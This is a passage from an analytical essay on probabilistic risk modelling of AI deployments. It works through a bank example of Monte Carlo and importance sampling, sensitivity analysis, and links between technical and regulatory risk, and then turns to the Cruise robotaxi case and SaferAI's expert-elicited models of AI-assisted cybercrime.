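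Latin hypercube sampling reduces some of the noise. It divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices and draws one value from each, so 1,000 simulated years would include exactly 300 with weak oversight. Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation* describes a version of this as the program's default method. Latin hypercube sampling controls how often each input takes each value but leaves the combinations to chance, so I expect it to help less with losses that occur only when several things go wrong together.

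### Rare events and importance sampling

For a rare event, the error relative to the probability matters more than the error itself. Dividing the standard error by p gives

√((1 − p) / (Np))

Estimating the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million runs. With only 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs.

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The analyst draws from altered probabilities and multiplies each run's result by a weight, which is the run's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average remains correct as long as the altered model can still produce every outcome that contributes to it.

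Suppose that when a failure and a suspension coincide, there is a 1 in 430 chance that enough customers withdraw their money for the bank to need a rescue. The probability of a rescue in any year is then 0.043/430, or 1 in 10,000. The analyst can raise the 1 in 430 to 1 in 2 and give each simulated rescue a weight of (1/430)/(1/2) = 1/215. Rescues now occur in 2.15% of runs, and about 4,600 runs give the same accuracy as a million did before.

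Biondini applies the method to a much rarer event, at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Its probability is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, and none of the 100,000 runs in an ordinary simulation came close. Simulating a coin that lands heads 70% of the time produces many more runs in that range, and weighting the results corrects for the coin's bias.

Choosing what to alter is difficult, and Biondini warns that a bad choice can make the error larger than in an ordinary simulation. To estimate the probability that a failure and a suspension coincide, the bank's analyst might assume that only weak oversight matters and simulate it in 99% of years. Years with strong oversight then have a weight of 0.70/0.01 = 70, and the variance is 12 times that of ordinary simulation. The analyst may also not notice the problem. In 10,000 runs, the agent fails and the regulator suspends it under strong oversight only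 once on average, and in 37% of simulations this never happens. The analyst would then report a probability of about 0.036, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.034 to 0.038, well below the true value of 0.043.

Importance sampling works best when the analyst already knows how the rare event happens. This seriously limits its use for AI systems, whose worst failures may occur in unfamiliar ways.

Runs are also scarce when the analyst wants to learn from something that has already happened. Suppose the agent has failed, the regulator has suspended it, and the bank wants the probability that its oversight was weak. The simplest method discards every run that doesn't match, which leaves about 430 out of 10,000. Chin and Cooper examined an alternative from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which fixes the known values and repeatedly redraws the others one at a time. Every run is then usable, but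 successive runs are no longer independent, and strong dependence between nodes can keep the simulation in one state for a long time. In their example, two nodes that almost always agree stayed in the same state for about 500 rounds on average, although each state had a probability of one half. A short simulation could easily have estimated that probability as 1. *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks* (Shachter and Peot, 2013) investigated methods closer to Henrion's that seem to work better with extreme probabilities.

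### Separating chance from ignorance

In the bank's model, the regulator suspends the agent with probability 0.60 after a failure under weak oversight. Suppose the bank doesn't know how strict the regulator is, and thinks this probability is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.90. The average is still 0.60. The uncertainty about the regulator's strictness is epistemic, while the uncertainty about whether a particular failure then leads to a suspension is aleatory.

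A two-level simulation separates uncertainty about parameters from chance variation in outcomes. The outer loop draws a value for each uncertain parameter. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many years of chance outcomes, and then the outer loop draws again. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes this arrangement for nuclear engineering. The output is one loss distribution per outer draw, together termed a "bundle" in the documentation of mc2d, a software package for two-level simulation. The method is a practical way to produce Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves.

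There are only two curves for the bank. The last column shows the results when a single loop draws a new level of strictness for every simulated year.

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator | Single loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of suspension after a failure, weak oversight | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 on average |
| Probability of failure and suspension together | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Expected profit | $0.44m | −$1.36m | −$0.46m |
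| 95% value at risk | $10m | $60m | $20m |

The single loop reproduces the original results, including a value at risk of $20m that is wrong for both regulators. It also doesn't show that the right decision depends on which regulator the bank faces. Finding out which one would be worth 0.5 × $0.44m = $0.22m.

Mixing the loops causes another error when the simulation covers several years. If the simulation redraws the regulator's strictness each year, lenient and strict years offset each other and the average annual loss approaches $3.46m. A real regulator's strictness is more likely to stay the same, so the average would approach either $2.56m or $4.36m.

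A single loop is good enough if the bank only wants the expected profit of deploying for one year. *How Many Monte Carlo Samples Are Needed for Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Analyses?* similarly concludes that health economists who want only expected costs and effects can use any number of inner runs per parameter draw. A two-level simulation takes much more computation, since 1,000 outer draws with 10,000 inner runs each come to ten million simulated years. That is quick for three yes-or-no nodes, but *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes the computation as often prohibitive for large engineering systems and develops a way to avoid the nested loops. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a single loop over uncertain parameters for simplicity.

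### Which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. A common method is to move one input from a low to a high value, keep the others at their base values, and record how the result changes. A tornado diagram shows these ranges as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. The table lists the ranges for six of the bank's inputs, each moved from 50% below its base value to 50% above.

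| Input | Range | Expected profit at low value | Expected profit at high value | Width of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from failure and suspension together | $30m to $90m | $0.83m | −$1.75m | $2.58m |
| Probability of failure, weak oversight | 0.10 to 0.30 | $0.73m | −$1.65m | $2.38m |
| Probability of weak oversight | 0.15 to 0.45 | $0.58m | −$1.50m | $2.08m |
| Probability of suspension after a failure, weak oversight | 0.30 to 0.90 | $0.44m | −$1.36m | $1.80m |
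| Probability of failure, strong oversight | 0.025 to 0.075 | −$0.12m | −$0.81m | $0.69m |
| Probability of suspension without a failure | 0.01 to 0.03 | −$0.28m | −$0.64m | $0.36m |

The average result can be much worse than −$1.75m, even though no bar extends below that. If the top four inputs are all at their high values, the expected loss after earnings is $9.12m. Adding up the four separate changes gives only $4.88m. The rest comes from interactions, because the model multiplies these inputs together. A higher probability of failure does more damage if a suspension is also more likely and more expensive.

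Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, criticise one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis for leaving most of the input space unexplored. They picture the possible values of the inputs as a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input at a time never reaches the corners, and with ten inputs it misses more than 99.75% of the space. If the inputs are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely, the unexplored space also holds more than 99.75% of the probability. The method is adequate for linear models, but fewer than one in ten of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed had a clearly linear model, and about a third used the method anyway. Some medical and economic papers ran a full Monte Carlo simulation and presented a tornado diagram beside it.

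The alternative is to vary all the inputs together and measure how much of the variance in the result each one explains. Suppose each of the bank's top four inputs is equally likely to be at its low or high value, independently of the others. The largest, the loss from both events together, explains 24% of the variance in expected profit by itself. Interactions between the inputs explain another 27%, which the tornado diagram doesn't show.

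Chance variation can hide an important parameter in such an analysis. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) simulates losses from a flood-like load on a protection system. The effect of an uncertain parameter that influences the load is easy to see when the simulation averages over the load, but scatter largely obscures it when the load is sampled as well. The same would happen in the bank example, where the regulator's strictness explains only about 0.5% of the variance in profit from one simulated year to the next. An analyst might therefore dismiss strictness, although knowing it could reverse the decision.

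Straub and colleagues therefore prefer to measure an input's importance by the value of learning it, the same calculation used to value the bank's audit. In their example of choosing among three sites for Swiss nuclear waste, a factor may strongly affect the probability that erosion exposes the waste without changing which site is best. In the bank's table, the probability of failure under strong oversight moves expected profit by $0.69m without changing its sign. Learning whether that probability is 0.025 or 0.075 would be worth nothing on its own, since the bank would stay out either way. Learning whether the loss from both events together is $30m or $90m would be worth 0.5 × $0.83m, or about $0.41m, if the two were equally likely.

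### Errors that more runs do not reduce

The standard errors above measure how far the simulation's estimate is likely to be from the model's exact answer. They don't account for errors in the model itself. If an agent under weak oversight fails with probability 0.30 instead of 0.20, the true expected loss is $4.65m, but a million runs using 0.20 would give $3.46m, with a 95% margin of about $0.02m. More runs would shrink that margin but leave the $1.19m error in place.

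An error in the structure can be as harmful. Suppose an analyst gets the marginal probabilities of failure and suspension right, at 0.095 and 0.0611, but simulates the two events as independent. Failure and suspension then coincide in 0.6% of years instead of 4.3%. The expected loss falls to $2.35m, and deployment appears to be the better choice, with an expected profit of $0.65m.

Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, compared four probabilistic methods on data from one polluted site in the United States. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of more than 16. The lowest came from a method that allowed the pollutant's concentration to change over time. Such differences come from how the analyst represents the problem, so a longer simulation would not remove them.

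EPA advises analysts to try plausible alternative models, and to report results for a range of assumptions when they suspect a dependence but lack the data to estimate it. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, classify a misspecified model as epistemic uncertainty, which suggests putting the alternatives in the outer loop. For example, the diagram might include an arrow from Failure to Suspension in only half of the outer draws. The analyst still has to decide how probable each diagram is, and can include only the diagrams she has thought of.

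## Links between technical, organisational and regulatory uncertainties

Simulating failure and suspension as independent events made deployment look profitable, even though each event had the right probability. This mistake also distorts the simulation's results for the bank's worst years.

| | Full diagram | Independent events |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Probability of suspension | 0.0611 | 0.0611 |
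| Probability of both | 0.043 | 0.0058 |
| Expected loss | $3.46m | $2.35m |
| Expected profit | −$0.46m | $0.65m |
| 95% value at risk | $20m | $20m |
| 99% value at risk | $60m | $20m |
| 95% expected shortfall | $54.4m | $24.6m |

The mistake shows up in expected shortfall, which falls by more than half, but not in the 95% value at risk. That is $20m in both columns because a $60m loss has a probability below 5% in both.

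The average changes only because a failure and a suspension together cost the bank $30m more than the two would separately. A real bank might face an extra cost like this if customers who would have forgiven an error leave once the regulator treats it as serious. The expected loss is therefore

0.095 × $10m + 0.0611 × $20m + P(both) × $30m = $2.17m + P(both) × $30m

and deployment pays on average if P(both) is below about 0.028. Without the extra $30m, the expected loss would be $2.17m with or without dependence, as in the shop example. The worst years would still differ, with an expected shortfall of $28.6m in the full diagram and $21.2m under independence.

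### Three ways to draw a link

Failure and suspension can be dependent for several reasons, and the reason determines what the bank can do about it. A direct arrow means that one event makes the other more likely, as when the agent makes a serious error and the regulator investigates and may suspend it. A common parent is a condition that affects both. For example, weak oversight lets more errors through and makes the regulator harsher when it discovers how the bank was supervising the agent. A shared external event, such as a court ruling that widens liability, affects every deployer at once.

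The bank's diagram contains a direct arrow and a common parent, and most of the dependence comes from the arrow. The overall probability of a suspension is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136 under weak oversight and 0.029 under strong oversight. If the analyst keeps these two figures but deletes the arrow from Failure to Suspension, the probability of both is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.136 + 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.029 = 0.0092

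This is about 1.6 times the figure under independence, compared with 7.4 times in the full diagram. The expected loss would be $2.45m, and the bank would deploy.

Deleting the arrow also distorts the value of safeguards. Suppose the bank can buy a filter that halves the probability of failure at either level of oversight. In the full diagram, reducing failures also lowers the probability of suspension from 6.1% to 4.1%, and the filter saves an average of $1.53m a year. Without the arrow, the probability of suspension stays at 6.1% and the filter saves only $0.61m.

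A liability ruling that looks harmless to a single bank can be a large risk for its insurer. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that a court makes deployers liable for an extra $40m in claims after each failure. If a bank's agent has a 9.5% chance of failing, adding a Ruling node with an arrow to Profit in the diagram raises the bank's expected loss by 0.10 × 0.095 × $40m = $0.38m. An insurer that covers 100 such banks expects to pay an extra $38m a year, but this is an average of a 90% chance of paying nothing extra and a 10% chance of paying about $380m. Covering more banks does not reduce the insurer's exposure to the ruling, even if their agents fail independently, because the same ruling applies to all of them.

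Insurers may already be exposed in this way. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies cover most of the AI agent risk insurers carry, without pricing it. They also warn that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a shared technical fault is another possible common cause.

### How engineers have modelled organisations

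The bank's diagram represents an entire organisation as one node with two states. Engineers have studied organisations in more detail, often after accidents. In July 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Paté-Cornell (1993), in *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident*, traced the events in the accident sequence to the human decisions and actions that had influenced them, and then traced those decisions to their organisational roots. For example, the way oil companies defined their profit centres put financial pressure on production, and inspection and maintenance suffered.

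Including the organisation in the analysis widens the choice of remedies. Paté-Cornell could consider changing maintenance procedures as well as adding backup equipment, the remedy that would follow from a purely technical model. A related paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, builds an explicit probabilistic model.

An influence diagram derived from one disaster may fit only that disaster. To avoid this, *Human and Organizational Error in Operations of Marine Systems* (1993) reduces influence diagrams of Piper Alpha to a general template for high-pressure gas operations. The template keeps the central causes, omits details specific to the platform, and is used to compare possible improvements.

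Murphy and Paté‐Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, turned this kind of analysis into a general method called System-Action-Management. The analyst begins with a quantitative model of the physical system and adds the individual actions that affect it. She then links those actions to management factors such as incentives, training and selection criteria. In the simplest case the calculation is

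P(failure | management) = Σ P(failure | action) × P(action | management)

where the sum runs over the possible actions.

Suppose the bank's reviewers either check the agent's payments properly or approve them without checking. The agent's probability of failure is 0.02 in a year when they check and 0.26 in a year when they don't. If the probability that they don't check is 0.75 under weak oversight and 0.125 under strong oversight, the formula gives the original failure probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. The new node leaves the prediction unchanged but gives the bank something specific to fix. If the reviewers earn a bonus for speed, and scrapping it would lower the 0.75 to 0.40, the probability of failure under weak oversight would fall from 0.20 to about 0.12.

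Murphy and Paté-Cornell provide four models for estimating how people will act. Three describe how a person forms an intention, whether by choosing rationally, by choosing with limited information and attention, or by following rules. The fourth describes whether the person carries it out. The choice of model matters for the reviewers because ending a bonus should influence someone who weighs costs and benefits, but may have little effect on someone who is following a bad procedure. Paté-Cornell and Murphy draw on three studies that applied the framework to Piper Alpha, the space shuttle's heat shield and the risks to patients from anaesthesia.

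The Influence Diagrams Approach, which Embrey and colleagues developed for the nuclear industry in the 1980s, estimates the probability of human error from the judgement of a group of plant supervisors, designers and human-factors specialists. The group defines the error precisely and draws a diagram of what influences it. In one nuclear version, seven conditions such as stress, morale, competence and task design affect the error through three intermediate nodes: the quality of information, the organisation, and personal factors. If each has two states, the group needs 43 probabilities, compared with 135 if all seven conditions were linked directly to the error.

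The group then compares the calculated probability with its own direct estimate and revises its answers if the two disagree. This can catch mistakes, but it may also move the result back towards the intuition that the calculation was supposed to improve. The method needs little data and explicitly represents dependence between conditions, but the accuracy of its probabilities is much less clear.

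### Scoring observable factors

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose something simpler for companies outside the technology industry. They list 64 observable factors, such as data sensitivity, past security incidents and the maturity of a compliance framework, so that teams can look for evidence instead of guessing at a likelihood. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one level to a five-level rating of likelihood or impact, starting from 1. A system with many users and data that are both very sensitive and very valuable therefore has an impact rating of at least 4. The risk score is

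likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

where control effectiveness also has a rating from 1 to 5.

The list looks useful as a guide to evidence. Murphy and Matthews point out that teams have an incentive to play down risks, since a high rating may delay their project. A documented fact, such as the absence of any bias testing, is harder to dispute than a number someone made up. Such facts would help an auditor judge whether the bank's oversight is weak.

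The scoring is less convincing. Four relevant factors already produce the maximum rating, so a fifth does not raise it. A perfect rating for controls reduces the score to zero, a reduction few real controls would justify. Each factor adds one level regardless of which others are present, so the rule does not represent interactions between them. Murphy and Matthews let assessors adjust ratings by judgement when factors interact, but leave a proper treatment to future research. They also acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organisations.

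Weak oversight, for example, makes a failure four times as likely and doubles its average cost from $20m to $40m, because a suspension more often follows. The expected loss from failures therefore rises eightfold, from $1m to $8m. Murphy and Matthews try to separate likelihood from impact to avoid double counting, but oversight affects both. Even if a team entered it under both, raising likelihood from 2 to 3 and impact from 3 to 4, the score would only double.

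### The Cruise case

The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how these links work. After a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into its path, the robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Cruise reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, that the software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over instead of staying where it was (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The car dragged the woman about 20 feet as it pulled over.

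The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) describes how Cruise then reported the crash to the commission, which regulates passenger services. The next day a Cruise manager phoned to say that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but he did not mention the dragging. The commission requested video on October 5 and received the full recording on October 19.

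Cruise also gave NHTSA an incomplete account. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff tried to show NHTSA the video on October 3, but the part showing the dragging did not play. They supplied a copy later that day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and the company did not correct this in another report ten days after the crash.

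Cruise, summarising its law firm's findings, said that staff had expected officials to watch the video and ask questions. Its leaders had been preoccupied with correcting media reports that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation.

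The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, on the separate grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under a 2020 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission, this also suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, and in November it recalled the software on all 950 units.

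The penalties were small for a company of this size. Cruise paid the commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It also agreed to a $1.5m penalty from NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, for a total of about $2.1m. The disruption was far worse, with Fortune describing a purge of Cruise's leadership and layoffs of about a quarter of its staff. The programme ended when GM (2024) stopped funding robotaxis, a restructuring that it expected to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash.

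A diagram of the case needs at least the following arrows.

| Arrow | What happened | Could an analyst have drawn it before October 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response after a collision → injury | The car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Yes in general terms, though this sequence was hard to foresee |
| Injury → permit suspension | The DMV found the cars unsafe | Yes, state rules listed this ground |
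| Poor disclosure → permit suspension | The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Yes, state rules listed this ground separately |
| Permit suspension → loss of passenger authority | The second followed automatically | Yes, with probability 1 |
| Poor disclosure → penalties | Cruise paid about $2.1m | Yes, and the law limited some of the amounts |
| Poor leadership → poor disclosure | The law firm blamed poor leadership | Yes, but its strength would have been a guess |
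| Permit suspension → end of programme | GM gave other reasons | Yes, but its strength is still unclear |

Most of the regulatory arrows were in published rules, so a careful reader could have drawn them without data on past accidents. The technical arrows were harder to draw. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) includes a blog post in which Cruise stated that its simulations covered pedestrians lying on the ground. But neither Cruise's driving and simulations nor the standard industry scenarios had included this combination of events. The software had to choose between stopping and pulling over, so an analyst could have covered the combination, without imagining it exactly, by adding a node for making that choice wrongly. The probability of that error would have been harder to estimate.

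Earlier incidents gave mixed evidence about how the regulators would act. According to a rehearing request published by SFCTA (2023), San Francisco's county transportation authority, driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 7, 2023. This might have suggested that a suspension was becoming more likely. Yet the commission had this evidence when it approved Cruise's expanded service without imposing new conditions, which would have suggested the opposite.

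The Cruise case also suggests that the bank's diagram could include a Disclosure node, with arrows from Failure and Oversight and an arrow to Suspension. Oversight describes how well the bank supervises its agent before a failure, while Cruise's disclosure problems arose after the crash, partly in response to it. Suppose that after a failure the regulator suspends the agent with probability 0.10 if the bank reports everything and 0.90 if it does not, and that the bank reports everything with probability 0.375 under weak oversight and 0.875 under strong oversight. These numbers reproduce the original suspension probabilities of 0.60 under weak oversight and 0.20 under strong oversight.

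If the bank could guarantee full reporting, the probability of suspension after a failure would be 0.10 regardless of the state of oversight. Its expected loss would fall from $3.46m to $1.79m and deployment would earn $1.21m on average, which would make a binding reporting procedure one of the best safeguards available. The Cruise case does not establish that the effect is this large, because the DMV also found the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

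### A regulatory shock without an accident

Regulatory losses can also occur when the technology has not failed. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use them. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

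The courts then disagreed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

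The bank's model covers such events only through the 0.02 probability of suspension without a failure. Better testing cannot reduce that probability, so even an agent that never failed would cost the bank an average of $0.4m a year. These suspensions also have different causes from failures. A company that builds on another firm's model might add a node for the supplier's legal position, with an arrow to every one of its systems that uses the model. Giving this node a single "court decision" as its parent would be a mistake, because two courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related designations.

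### Probabilities for legal events

Published law often shows which arrows to draw, as it did for Cruise, but rarely how probable each event is, and past cases are usually too few to estimate this. Suppose regulators have supervised 20 comparable AI agents for a year each and never suspended one that had not failed. If the true probability of such a suspension were 13.9% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, because 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with any annual probability up to about 14%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 agent-years without such a suspension. Old cases also become less relevant, and Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for models based on past losses to keep up.

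The bank therefore has to ask specialists, mostly lawyers, for the probability of a specific event, such as "the regulator orders the bank to stop using the agent for at least 30 days before the end of the year". Such an event will clearly either happen or not, whereas "regulatory trouble" is too vague to have a probability.

A lawyer may find it easier to judge the steps leading to such an order. After a failure under weak oversight, she might put the probability that the regulator learns of it at 0.95, that it then investigates at 0.90, and that the investigation ends in a suspension at 0.70. Multiplying these gives about 0.60, which is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that oversight is weak. There may be useful data on a single step even when there are none on the whole event, such as figures on how often an appeals court overturns a regulator.

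Splitting an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely, because each chain of steps covers only one route to the outcome. A lawyer who estimates the chance that a particular lawsuit will widen liability may forget that another court or the legislature could do the same. The bank needs the probability that liability widens by at least one route. It cannot treat the routes as independent, since the same political pressure may affect all of them.

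The lawyers should write down their estimates before they discuss them. Murphy and Matthews describe how the first number people hear tends to constrain their later judgements, even when new information suggests a different value. It also seems wise to include lawyers with no stake in whether the deployment goes ahead. If one lawyer answers 0.30 and another 0.90, averaging them hides the disagreement. The analyst can instead put both values in the outer loop of a two-level simulation, as with the lenient and strict regulators.

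Often the bank doesn't need a precise figure at all. With its original numbers and no audit, it should not deploy even if a suspension without a failure were impossible, so refining the 0.02 on its own is a waste of effort. This changes if a perfectly reliable audit finds that oversight is strong. Writing s for the probability of suspension without a failure, the expected profit is then

$3m − 0.05 × $20m − 0.95 × s × $20m = $2m − $19m × s

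and the bank should deploy if s is below about 10.5%. The 20 agents without a suspension cannot settle the question, since they are compatible with probabilities up to 14%. But a lawyer who knows what powers the regulator has, and how it has used them against other banks, may be able to judge whether s is above or below 10.5% without being able to tell 2% from 4%.

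## What published AI risk simulations include and leave out

The bank's figures are invented, but simulating a real AI risk requires evidence for every number, and few records exist of past losses from AI systems. The research organisation SaferAI asked specialists for estimates, then used an AI model to simulate additional specialists. Elija Perrier simulated a delivery business using probability distributions chosen by analogy. An older project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks, mapped disagreements about the long-term future of AI but quantified much less of its map.

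### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present SaferAI's nine models, which cover attacks ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. Each is a Bayesian network that estimates what one kind of attack costs its victims in a year:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

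The team worked in six steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains in more detail:

1. Choose the scenarios. There are hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and method, and the team kept nine that seemed realistic and that AI seemed likely to affect.
2. Break each scenario into factors that a specialist can estimate. The probability of success is a product of probabilities for separate stages, each conditional on success at the stage before.
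3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. These baseline figures come from past cases and published statistics, and a specialist reviews them.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability for each factor.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system of a given capability.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

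One scenario concerns attacks on small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Without AI, the team estimates that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each successful attack costs about $0.8m. Multiplying these gives a total cost of $102m a year.

Some of the evidence behind these figures is contradictory. The damage estimate assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, but one survey the team consulted found that 56% pay. Using 56% would raise the damage per success by only about 18%, because most of the damage is the $650,000 cost of recovery. An error in the number of groups would be more serious, since the total would double if there were 20 groups.

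The team tested the review in step 3 by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch gross errors, but the team tested only one person, and a reviewer might miss smaller errors.

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as measures of capability. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

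Real AI systems do not fit such a ranking neatly. The best system on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because the ranks of the solved tasks add up to 113 and 14 is the most tasks, counting up from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that (1 to 14 add up to 105). The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, and the other three it solved were harder.

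The scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and the team's October 2025 simulations used a score of 55%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the results Murray and colleagues give for "state of the art" AI describe 2025. Their other setting, in which AI can solve nearly all the benchmark tasks, is probably the better guide to late 2026.

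### Human experts and simulated ones

A Delphi study collects estimates from several experts separately, lets them compare answers, and then asks them to revise their estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such answers from each person. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, and answered again.

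The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 1. The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

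The nine specialists covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team relied on simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional identities, such as a network defender and a malware analyst, and had it answer a fixed series of questions as each one. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible ones. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round.

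In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound in a model that multiplies its factors. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In practice, the simulated and human estimates of the increase from AI sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

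The humans' estimates were not necessarily more accurate. Their estimates of total risk had such a long upper tail that the mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated values, so a few very high answers account for much of the gap. But the simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, even though the question stated that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps only because all five were versions of one AI model and shared the same opinions.

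Some evidence supports simulated panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the panels' estimates and known benchmark results. In one comparison, a simulated panel's estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other. However, benchmark results are much easier to estimate than the number of criminals who will take up a new tool, which nobody knows. SaferAI's simulated and human experts disagreed most on quantities of this kind.

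### Asking for the parts or the whole

Researchers can also ask experts directly how likely the final outcome is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The specialists' median estimate was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities.

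An expert who estimates a cybercrime risk directly can consider anything they think important, such as whether profitable attacks attract more criminals or whether companies spend more on defence after heavy losses. A model built from separate factors includes such reactions only if its designers thought of them. Experts may also agree on every factor but reject the formula that combines them, in which case their agreement on the factors hides the main uncertainty.

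The argument for asking experts about parts of a risk is that narrow questions are easier to answer and the answers show where the risk comes from. If two experts estimate total losses of $100m and $1bn, the totals don't show why they differ. Separate estimates might show that one expects 10 criminal groups and the other 100, so they would know what to argue about. Detail also has drawbacks, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges. Each expert may imagine a different version of the attack, and their combined answers could then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

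It seems sensible to ask experts to estimate the total as well as the model's inputs, and to investigate large differences between their total and the model's. The cybercrime models would be more convincing if the nine specialists had also estimated the total before they saw the one calculated from their answers.

### What the models found

AI with 2025 capabilities raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur email fraud. The estimates were higher still for AI that can solve nearly all the benchmark tasks. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

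Murray and colleagues measured each factor's share of the change with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate by half, the total triples. The increase in attackers accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the change, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37%.

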